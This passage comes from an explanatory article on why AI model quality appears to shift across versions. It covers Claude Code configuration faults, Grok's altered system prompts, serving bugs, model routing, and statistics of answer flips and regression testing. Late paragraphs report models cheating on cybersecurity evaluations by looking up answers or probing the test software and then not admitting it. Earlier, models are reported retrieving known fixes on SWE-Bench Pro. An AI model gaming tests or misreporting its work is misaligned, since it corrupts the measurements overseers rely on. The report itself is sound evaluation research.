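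The third change came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. A new instruction in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, so the limit could reduce the quality of its work.

These faults looked like one broad decline because they affected different people at different times. A programmer who used the default effort and often returned to old sessions would have had one problem from 4 March, two from 26 March, none from 10 April, and a new one from 16 April. Someone who had set the effort by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

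Outsiders also had trouble working out what had changed. Stella Laurenzo of AMD analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner and research it less beforehand, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). These symptoms fit Anthropic's report, but the dates fit less well. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* says that she saw shallower reasoning from the start of the year, two months before the first change. Anthropic had also made Claude's thinking less visible in the interface, so her logs may partly reflect what the tool displayed. Some users pointed to falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft noted that the runs used different sets of tasks and that their scores differed little on the tasks they shared.

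### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

The tests did pick up the effect of lower effort, which Anthropic judged acceptable. They missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A benchmark would probably have missed it too, since a benchmark task normally starts in a new session and runs without a break. But idle sessions are common for heavy users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he wrote more prompts in such sessions than in new ones.

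Anthropic tested the length instruction for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method called ablation. If the score rises when a line is removed, that line was probably doing harm. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed it.

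Such a small drop is easy to miss. If a model scores about 70% and each version of the prompt gets one run, a difference of 3 points reaches 1.96 standard errors only when the number of tasks is at least

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,800

Comparing the results task by task or repeating the runs reduces that number, but many coding benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks or fewer. A team can also make the opposite mistake, since testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some 3% drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models got worse. But Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size, or say whether it means 3 percentage points or 3% of the score.

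None of the three changes affected the API, where developers choose the effort level, send the history and write the system prompt themselves. A tester who ran Opus 4.6 through the API in February and again in April should have got the same score, apart from noise. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic publishes benchmark results and then changes the prompt in its product, so the published scores no longer describe what users get.

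### How much reasoning effort moves a score

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the same models at each effort setting with the same tasks and prompts. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, which each model tried once per setting. The researchers ran the GPQA Diamond questions four times and the 30 competition problems of AIME 2026 ten times. All figures are percentages.

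| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA Diamond | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
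| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME 2026 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |

With identical weights, Luna solved 35 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks without reasoning and 63 at the highest reasoning setting tested, a gain of 31.5 percentage points, or about 4.5 standard errors. Sol solved three fewer tasks at extra high than at high, which could easily be chance.

Claude Sonnet 5 scores 10 points lower on AIME and 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond at medium than at high. This gives some idea of how the change could have affected the models in the April report, but Sonnet 5 is newer, and companies set these levels separately for each model, so Sonnet 4.6 may have lost more or less.

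Effort also changes how a model works. In Claude Code, it affects how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). This can inflate a benchmark score if the model uses the extra steps to look up answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, models fix problems in real software projects, and the original set-up left the correct fixes in each project's history. Sol looked up the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. These figures are rough because they come from 44 tasks with one run each, but most of the apparent benefit of effort here probably came from finding the answers.

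The benefit also depends on the model and the task. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano. *CaveBench* (2026) found that, on 200 questions about physical devices shown in images, high effort raised a Sol model from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model from 15.5% to 8.0%. Changing the setting can also change behaviour, as it did when Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning.

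A model may not run at the setting a tester chooses, because some providers accept a level that their model doesn't have and substitute another. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in large companies, Kimi K3 runs at high when set to medium, and Gemini 3.8 Flash runs at high when set to extra high. A tester who doesn't choose a setting gets the provider's default, which is high for Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

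### Changes to Grok's system prompt

The word limits in Claude Code had a small effect, but a few lines of prompt can have a much larger one. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by IT-Online. Grok then kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources in February. After the May incident, it promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

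Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to a code update on 7 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the update let an outdated instruction into the system prompt, and Grok began to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. A review of prompt edits can miss a fault like this if code elsewhere changes the prompt.

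The claim that the weights stayed the same comes from xAI itself, but the timing supports it. The update was active for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), and such a sudden start and end fit a prompt change much better than retraining. A benchmark run through the API would most likely have missed both incidents, because API developers write their own system prompts.

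OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to change but less influential than post-training. That is plausible for a general tendency such as flattery, which OpenAI had tried to reduce in GPT-4o with a new prompt. But a single instruction was evidently enough to change what a model says about one subject, or whether it imitates extremists.

### Serving faults and numerical precision

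Server faults affect API customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, and these servers gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. On Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, the share never exceeded 0.18%, so the same model was more reliable there.

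A benchmark would have been unlikely to detect the fault in its early weeks. Even if every misdirected answer had been wrong, a score of 80% would have fallen by only 0.008 × 80 = 0.64 points. The same calculation gives 12.8 points for the worst hour, but the real loss must have been far smaller, because a worse answer is often still correct.

The second fault began on 25 August with a bad configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code contained obvious errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic doesn't give the share of traffic affected by this fault or the next.

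The third fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so 0.4000 and 0.4010 both become 0.4004. The TPU software carried out some steps in 32 bits, which can distinguish the two numbers. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was excluded from the selection. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

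This bug depended partly on how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

Providers can also reduce precision deliberately, by storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This rounds every weight, so it technically changes them, but the provider has done no training and may keep the model's name. The API serves the rounded model too, so a large enough benchmark would show any serious loss of quality. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that the faults of 2025 were all mistakes.

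Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error. A model that writes one wrong token in a calculation may correct it and still get the right answer on the benchmark. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It now tells developers in its documentation that if a model whose weights have not changed starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

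### Several models under one name

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT a combination of models. A fast model answered most questions, a reasoning model took the harder ones, and a program called a router chose between them for each message. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over. The average score of such a system is

score = Σ (share of questions sent to model i × accuracy of model i on them)

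On SimpleQA without web access, the fast model scored 46%, the reasoning model 55% and the small reasoning model 22%. If the router sent a random 10% of questions to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast one, the overall score would be 46.9%. Raising that share to 30% would increase the score to 48.7% without changing any model. A router that picked the questions on which reasoning helps would gain more. If a user selected the reasoning model, ran out of quota and was switched to the small reasoning model, accuracy would drop from 55% to 22%.

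The share of requests routed to each model changes over time. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models by hand. Soon after GPT-5's launch, chief executive Sam Altman said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing separate routing for sensitive conversations, which works message by message, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT reproduced by Willison (2025). On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free and cheap Go plans to reasoning models, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. For these users, ChatGPT may have become worse at hard questions that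 day without any change in the weights.

OpenAI gave developers direct access to the reasoning model through the API. A GPT-5 benchmark run through the API therefore tested a model that answered only a minority of the questions in ChatGPT. Routing may be one reason Kirgis and colleagues found different behaviour on the website and in the API. Coding tools can also mix models. Users quoted by InfoQ say that Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this is visible only in detailed logs.

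By late 2026, the model behind a name in ChatGPT also depended on the user's plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when GPT-6 was introduced in ordinary chats on 7 October, most paying customers got GPT-6 Sol, users on the free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. In ChatGPT's Work mode, a default preset can determine both the model and the effort. On 26 October, OpenAI warned that some subscribers might find GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Anyone comparing results from before and after that day would need to know about the change in both model and effort.

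## What does a change in the average score hide?

A benchmark score can stay almost the same while the model changes its answers to a large share of the questions. A new version usually gets some questions right that the old one got wrong, but also loses some that the old one got right. The change in the average is only the difference between these gains and losses. In recent tests of open and commercial models, the losses were often more than half as large as the gains. People who built something on the old version may notice the losses first, because a task that used to work now fails.

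### Flips and churn

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, and churn is the share of items that flipped in either direction. Suppose that both versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 220 |

The score rises from 70% to 72%, but churn is (60 + 80) / 1,000 = 14%. Readers can't calculate churn from the two scores alone, because those scores are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 280.

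Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of negative flips by all items, which gives 60 / 1,000 = 6% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old version got right, which gives 60 / 700 = 8.6%. The gap can be much wider on a hard benchmark. When Sheng and Lu compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, they found 365 negative flips, which is 29.3% of the 1,245 items that Qwen 2.5 got right but 12.2% of all 3,000 items.

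Churn also affects how certain a gain is. The usual test for paired results, which *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) traces back to McNemar in 1947, ignores every item that did not flip:

z = (positive flips − negative flips) / sqrt(positive flips + negative flips)

In the example, z = 20 / sqrt(140) = 1.7, so the gain could be due to chance. If the same 2 points had come from 25 positive and 5 negative flips, z would be 3.7 and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

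### Flips that happen by chance

Some flips occur even when the model has not changed. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, the result will differ between two runs half the time. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) measured this noise by moving the date in the system prompt forward by one day. In the median combination of model and benchmark, 4.3% of items changed between right and wrong, with a range of 1.0% to 22.9%. Changing the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, had about the same effect. In the example above, roughly 20 of the 60 negative flips might therefore be noise.

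To separate real changes from noise, a tester can ask each question several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to successive versions of small open models, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. Cacioli then borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For each question, p is the share of the ten answers that were right, and the index is

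RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

S_diff = sqrt(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

SEM = SD × sqrt(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of p across questions. The reliability r is close to 1 if five of the ten answers to each question give nearly the same result as the other five. A question counts as reliably better if its RCI is above 1.96 and reliably worse if its RCI is below −1.96.

### From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3

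Cacioli's clearest results come from comparing Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B, with Qwen 3's thinking mode off. The average score rose by 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%. Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 of the 2,000 questions (15.3%) and reliably worse on 254 (12.7%), so performance changed reliably on 28% of the benchmark. It gained in economics, physics and psychology but lost ground in law. A law firm that upgraded because of the higher average could have got a worse model for its own work.

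Among the questions that changed reliably, the median shift was 0.9, or nine answers out of ten. But the index is too lenient with some questions. For the Qwen pair, S_diff is 0.055, so a shift of only two answers in ten counts as reliable. If both versions had an even chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would differ by at least that much about half the time. The index allows this because it uses one average error for every question, and most questions had almost no noise. Cacioli acknowledges this simplification and reports that with separate errors for easy and hard questions, even more changes counted as reliable. Chance can't explain most of the Qwen results, since 84% of the changed questions shifted by at least four answers, which would happen only 12% of the time on a question where both versions had an even chance.

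Cacioli also compared the counts with a permutation baseline, made by randomly swapping the version labels 1,000 times. In 95% of these shuffles, at most 299 questions appeared to get better, and the limit for questions getting worse was also 299. The 306 improvements exceeded that limit, but the 254 declines did not.

That result seems to say that the declines could be noise, but the baseline probably tested something else. If a shuffle swaps all ten answers to a question together, a decline becomes an improvement, and the total stays at 560. The 95% limit for either direction is then

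560 / 2 + 1.645 × sqrt(560) / 2 ≈ 299

which is the limit that Cacioli reports. Two counts that add up to 560 can't both exceed 299, however real the changes are. The comparison therefore shows that the changes leaned towards improvement, and leaves open how many of the declines were due to chance.

Cacioli also tested Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but the paper reports 426 reliably changed questions in one place and 591 in another, so those results are hard to use.

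### Regression toward the middle

In the Qwen comparison, scores could only improve on questions that the old version nearly always got wrong. Where scores changed on questions that it nearly always got right, most fell. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, which is unrelated to the software sense of "regression" as a fault in a new version. It would happen even between two equally good models. Tests built from questions that the old version got wrong therefore favour the new version, as with GPT-5 Instant, while tests built from questions that the old version got right favour the old one.

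Negative flips therefore don't show that an update was bad, because every update between imperfect models produces some. A developer who tests a new version only on cases the old one handled well will always see a decline or no change.

Regression toward the middle doesn't easily explain Qwen 3's losses in law, though, because it would have affected every subject, and the other three improved.

### Flips in commercial models

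Cacioli left open whether larger models behave the same way. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found that they do. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and IFBench (following exact instructions). Each model answered each question 50 times at medium reasoning effort. They counted a question as changed only if its share of right answers moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of questions.

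| Update and test | Change in average (points) | Reliably better (%) | Reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

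Every row has both gains and losses, and so does the direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with Sol. Noise is unlikely to be the cause. Xu and Wu shuffled the individual answers between versions, which removes any real change, and no question counted as changed in at least 95% of the shuffles.

Changes on individual questions can be more certain than the change in the average score. On Omni-MATH, Sol became reliably worse on 15 of 100 problems and reliably better on nine. Those 24 changes are almost certainly real, but the difference between 15 and nine is only 1.2 standard errors, so Sol could have come out ahead on another 100 problems from the same source.

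Most of Sol's net loss on IFBench came from formatting. Its score fell 3.9 points under the stricter grading but 0.04 points under the looser grading, which ignores small differences in layout. A program that needs the exact format would still break, as software did in 2023 when GPT-4 changed how it returned code.

These churn figures are probably higher than a typical benchmark would give. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still gave mixed results, and rejected MMLU-Pro because the results were mixed on only two of 30 trial questions.

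### What a single run misses

Most published comparisons run each question once or a few times and report the average. To see what one run would have shown, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each question and version. Across all nine comparisons, 202 results had become reliably worse. In the single-answer comparison, 87 of these appeared as negative flips and the other 115, more than half, did not. Another 88 negative flips appeared on questions with no reliable decline, so about half of all the flips were doubtful or wrong.

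Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this. Cacioli compared single runs at temperature 0 with the ten-answer results for the Llama pair, using the lower of the two conflicting counts. The single runs missed 179 of 425 reliable changes (42%), because a model can go from nine right answers in ten to six on a question without changing its most likely answer. Of the 329 flips in the single runs, 83 (25%) were not reliable changes. Cacioli's abstract gives this 25% as a share of unchanged questions, but it is a share of the flips. About 5% of the unchanged questions flipped.

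Repeated runs require many answers, however. Xu and Wu needed 135,000 for three models. API-efficient alternative would be to run every question once, repeat only the questions that flipped, and judge those by the new answers. That would remove most of the false alarms but would still miss the losses that the first run did not show.

### Can anyone predict which items will flip?

If a developer could tell which questions a new version was likely to get wrong after the old version got them right, a person could check those answers. Sheng and Lu looked for such a warning sign in five updates between similar open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They treated the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately. Each model answered each question once, at temperature 0. The table shows the five main updates on two of the six benchmarks. "Lost" is the percentage of questions the old version got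 right that the new version got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro, change | MMLU-Pro, lost | MATH, change | MATH, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4 | +19.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3 | +7.5 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1 | +23.6 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3 | +1.8 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7 | +32.0 | 17.7 |

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had almost the same MMLU-Pro score, but Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had got right. Many of these answers were probably close to guesses, since the models had to choose an option without writing out their reasoning.

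Sheng and Lu tested some signals that describe a single version, such as its confidence in its answer, the gap between its top two options, and how widely it spreads its attention over the prompt. Other signals compare the two versions, such as the KL divergence between their probabilities, the change in the probability assigned to the same answer, and the distance between their internal states. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random item that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

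No single signal worked best on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. On MATH it scored only 0.57 to 0.68, and adding a comparison of the two versions' probabilities clearly helped in three of the five updates. These comparisons helped most often on code, but those results are rough because HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update. Combining several signals rarely did better than using the best one.

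The good scores on MMLU-Pro also depend on knowing which answers the old version got right, and nobody knows that in ordinary use. Without this information, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. When the new version is unsure of its answer, it may well be wrong, but the old version was often wrong on the same question, so no correct answer was lost.

The old version's confidence doesn't reliably predict which answers will flip either. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had early OpenAI models classify online comments as toxic or harmless, running each comment 20 times to measure confidence. In 64% of negative flips, the old version had given the same answer every time.

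These signals haven't been tested on the best commercial models. Most require probabilities or internal states that providers don't release, and Sheng and Lu excluded models that reason before they answer.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

A developer with access to the weights can try to prevent negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit a base model to one task. When the base model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter, and some answers that were correct become wrong. Their method, MUSCLE, gives the new adapter a second round of training. It pulls the adapter's probabilities towards those of the new model when the adapter predicts the next token of a training example correctly, and towards those of the old model, which may have predicted the token correctly, when it doesn't.

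For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, MUSCLE reduced negative flips from 10.3% of all items to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%. Higher accuracy explains only part of the drop in negative flips, because they fell by 41% while total errors fell by 24%.

The method worked less well when the new model was much better than the old one. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on HellaSwag increased slightly. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the method lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 3 points and removed only 2% of the negative flips. Phi 1 had solved 3.4% of those problems, so the new model could learn little from it.

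The method's main drawback is that it requires an additional training run for every task and every update, with both models loaded. The new model may also inherit the old one's biases. Echterhoff and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion weights, one task at a time and without changes to the tokenizer. It is unknown whether the method would work for a frontier general assistant, and only the provider could try it on a closed model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in image classifiers, where a method that protects the categories a classifier already knows can make it worse at learning new ones.

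Sometimes a provider can add a new behaviour without retraining the part that answers questions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) compared ways of teaching a small image-and-text model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to decline questions that have no valid answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model declined 87% of such questions, up from 55%. But of 5,626 questions that did have an answer, it no longer answered 140 correctly that it had got right before, and it corrected only 33 earlier mistakes.

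The alternative was a separate filter that can replace an answer with a refusal but can't change it in any other way. At its strictest setting, the filter lost no right answers, but the model declined only 62% of the unanswerable questions. A looser setting lost eight right answers and raised the share declined to 74%. On a second set of images, fine-tuning lost only four of 912 answers, so the number of answers it loses depends heavily on the questions.

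### Sending risky questions to the old version

Another remedy is to keep both versions running and send the old one the questions that the new one is likely to get wrong. In the example of 1,000 questions, sending a random 10% to the old version would repair about six negative flips and undo about eight positive ones, for a net loss of about two right answers. A warning signal that caught 30% of the negative flips would repair 18, but it would be worth using only if it undid fewer than 18 of the 80 positive flips.

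Sheng and Lu tried this with a limit of 10% of the questions and got a clear net gain in one of three cases. For Gemma on HumanEval, comparing the two versions' probabilities caught five of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. For Llama on MBPP, another coding test, a similar signal caught 31% of negative flips but left accuracy unchanged. For Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics, accuracy fell slightly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance would probably do worse.

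This remedy is expensive if the signal compares both versions, because both then have to process every request. Customers of commercial models can also use it only until the provider shuts down the old version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026).

### Regression tests for applications

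Developers can also test a new version on their own tasks before they switch. After every change to ordinary software, programmers rerun cases that used to work, called regression tests, and a single failure usually means a bug. Language model updates would almost never pass every such test. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of results went from right to wrong across ten pairs of OpenAI models, and almost every update that raised overall accuracy also made at least one right answer wrong.

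They recommend testing groups of similar cases, called slices, and raising an alarm when accuracy on a slice falls below a set limit. In their dataset of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the data but 90% of the negative flips. A separate limit for toxic discussions could have revealed a problem that overall accuracy partly concealed.

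Different prompts need testing as well. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, accuracy on general web comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples. A developer who tested only the simple prompt would have attributed the loss to the model, although adding the two examples more than made up for it.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Verint, a software company whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku. It first removed candidate replacements that couldn't produce the required format, then compared the rest with Haiku on correct answers, "I don't know" replies, speed and style. A language model graded the answers, and three people graded 146 of them by hand to measure how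 often the model's grades were wrong.

On Verint's own questions, the automatic grader accepted about 90% of right answers but also 38% of wrong ones. A grader like this makes differences between models look too small. Leaving aside the uncertainty, which Casey and colleagues handle with a Bayesian model, the correction is

true difference = measured difference / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

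A measured gain of 5 points would mean a true gain of about 5 / (0.905 − 0.375) = 9.4 points. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement. After the correction, this model was 9.8 points better than Haiku on the company's questions (90% interval: 4.2 to 16.2).

Even this careful test compared averages, so it could have missed a group of customers whose questions Haiku had handled better. Verint's own test set also had only 51 questions. If a new model failed on a kind of question that came up in 1% of chats, or about 53,000 chats a month, a random set of 51 questions would include none of that kind 60% of the time.

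Building the tests takes most of the work, and later updates take less. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio spent a couple of months on its first change of model. Tursio then set up a fixed procedure that tests the new version, repairs the prompts that fail and repeats until everything passes. This cut the time to a couple of weeks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

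Few open-source developers seem to do any of this. Kim studied 5,139 code changes on GitHub that appeared to move an application off a model or service that its provider was retiring. Of the descriptions, 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checks results. For models that had already been shut down, an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, when developers could no longer run the old version for comparison.

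## Why are the scores of successive versions hard to compare?

A comparison of two versions is fair only if both are tested on the same questions, with the same software and the same grader. This often isn't possible with commercial models. The provider may have withdrawn the old version, and the benchmark, test software or AI grader may have changed since that version was tested. The new version may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, and behave differently as a result.

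### Withdrawn and unreleased versions

Once a provider shuts down a version, nobody outside the company can check its published scores. Peer review often takes longer than the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises, so a paper may describe a model that its readers can no longer run. They can test the successor, but if the result differs, they can't tell whether the study was wrong or the model changed.

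Open models largely avoid this problem, because anyone who has kept the weights can run them. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) could still test Llama 2, a 2023 model, alongside Gemini models from the summer of 2026.

Nobody seems to have counted how many published results can no longer be repeated. There is some evidence on the related problem of services changing while researchers rely on them. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. Updates to the service changed results that researchers had already obtained, including the ranking of the models they had tested. Anyone who copied older models' scores from an earlier paper and measured only a new model would have been comparing scores from two versions of the service.

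A published score can also belong to a version that customers never had. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic later released. Two versions with different scores may share a name. In May 2026, a month after Claude Mythos Preview launched, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a newer version of it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A results table with one row for "Mythos Preview" would have to leave out one version or mix the two.

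### Full, leaked and replaced benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful when most models get nearly everything right. Suppose a safety test has 500 conversations, and a new version fails in 0.5% of them instead of 1%. The failure rate has halved, but the difference is only 0.9 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. On a harder test of the same size, halving the failure rate from 30% to 15% would be a difference of 5.8 standard errors.

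OpenAI said it replaced its Standard safety tests because they had become "relatively saturated", and it used the harder Production Benchmarks for GPT-5.1. A reader who compared one model's Standard score with its successor's Production score would see an apparent sharp drop in safety even if the models were equally safe. OpenAI avoided this problem by also reporting Production scores for GPT-5.1's predecessors. If a provider withdraws an old version before anyone runs it on the new test, the two versions can never be compared on that test.

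Benchmarks can be replaced quickly. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests in which a model has to work out unfamiliar rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on the second test rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The organisers had already launched a third test in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it in one setup, which leaves later versions almost no room to improve.

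Questions can also leak into the training text, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would answer a share p of the others correctly, its score is

c + (1 − c) × p

A version that would score 60% gets 64% if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. Newer versions are more likely to have seen the test because their training text ends later. For instance, GPT-4o's training text could have included a benchmark published in early 2024 only after the January 2025 update. To check for memorisation, a tester can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the newer version leads the older one by eight points on the original questions but by four on the new ones, about half of its original lead may come from memorisation.

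A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. AISI gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and others probed the evaluation software or guessed. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, which AISI attributes to differences in training. A provider that trains its next version to cheat less may therefore lower that version's score on an ability test without reducing its ability.

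### The same model in two setups

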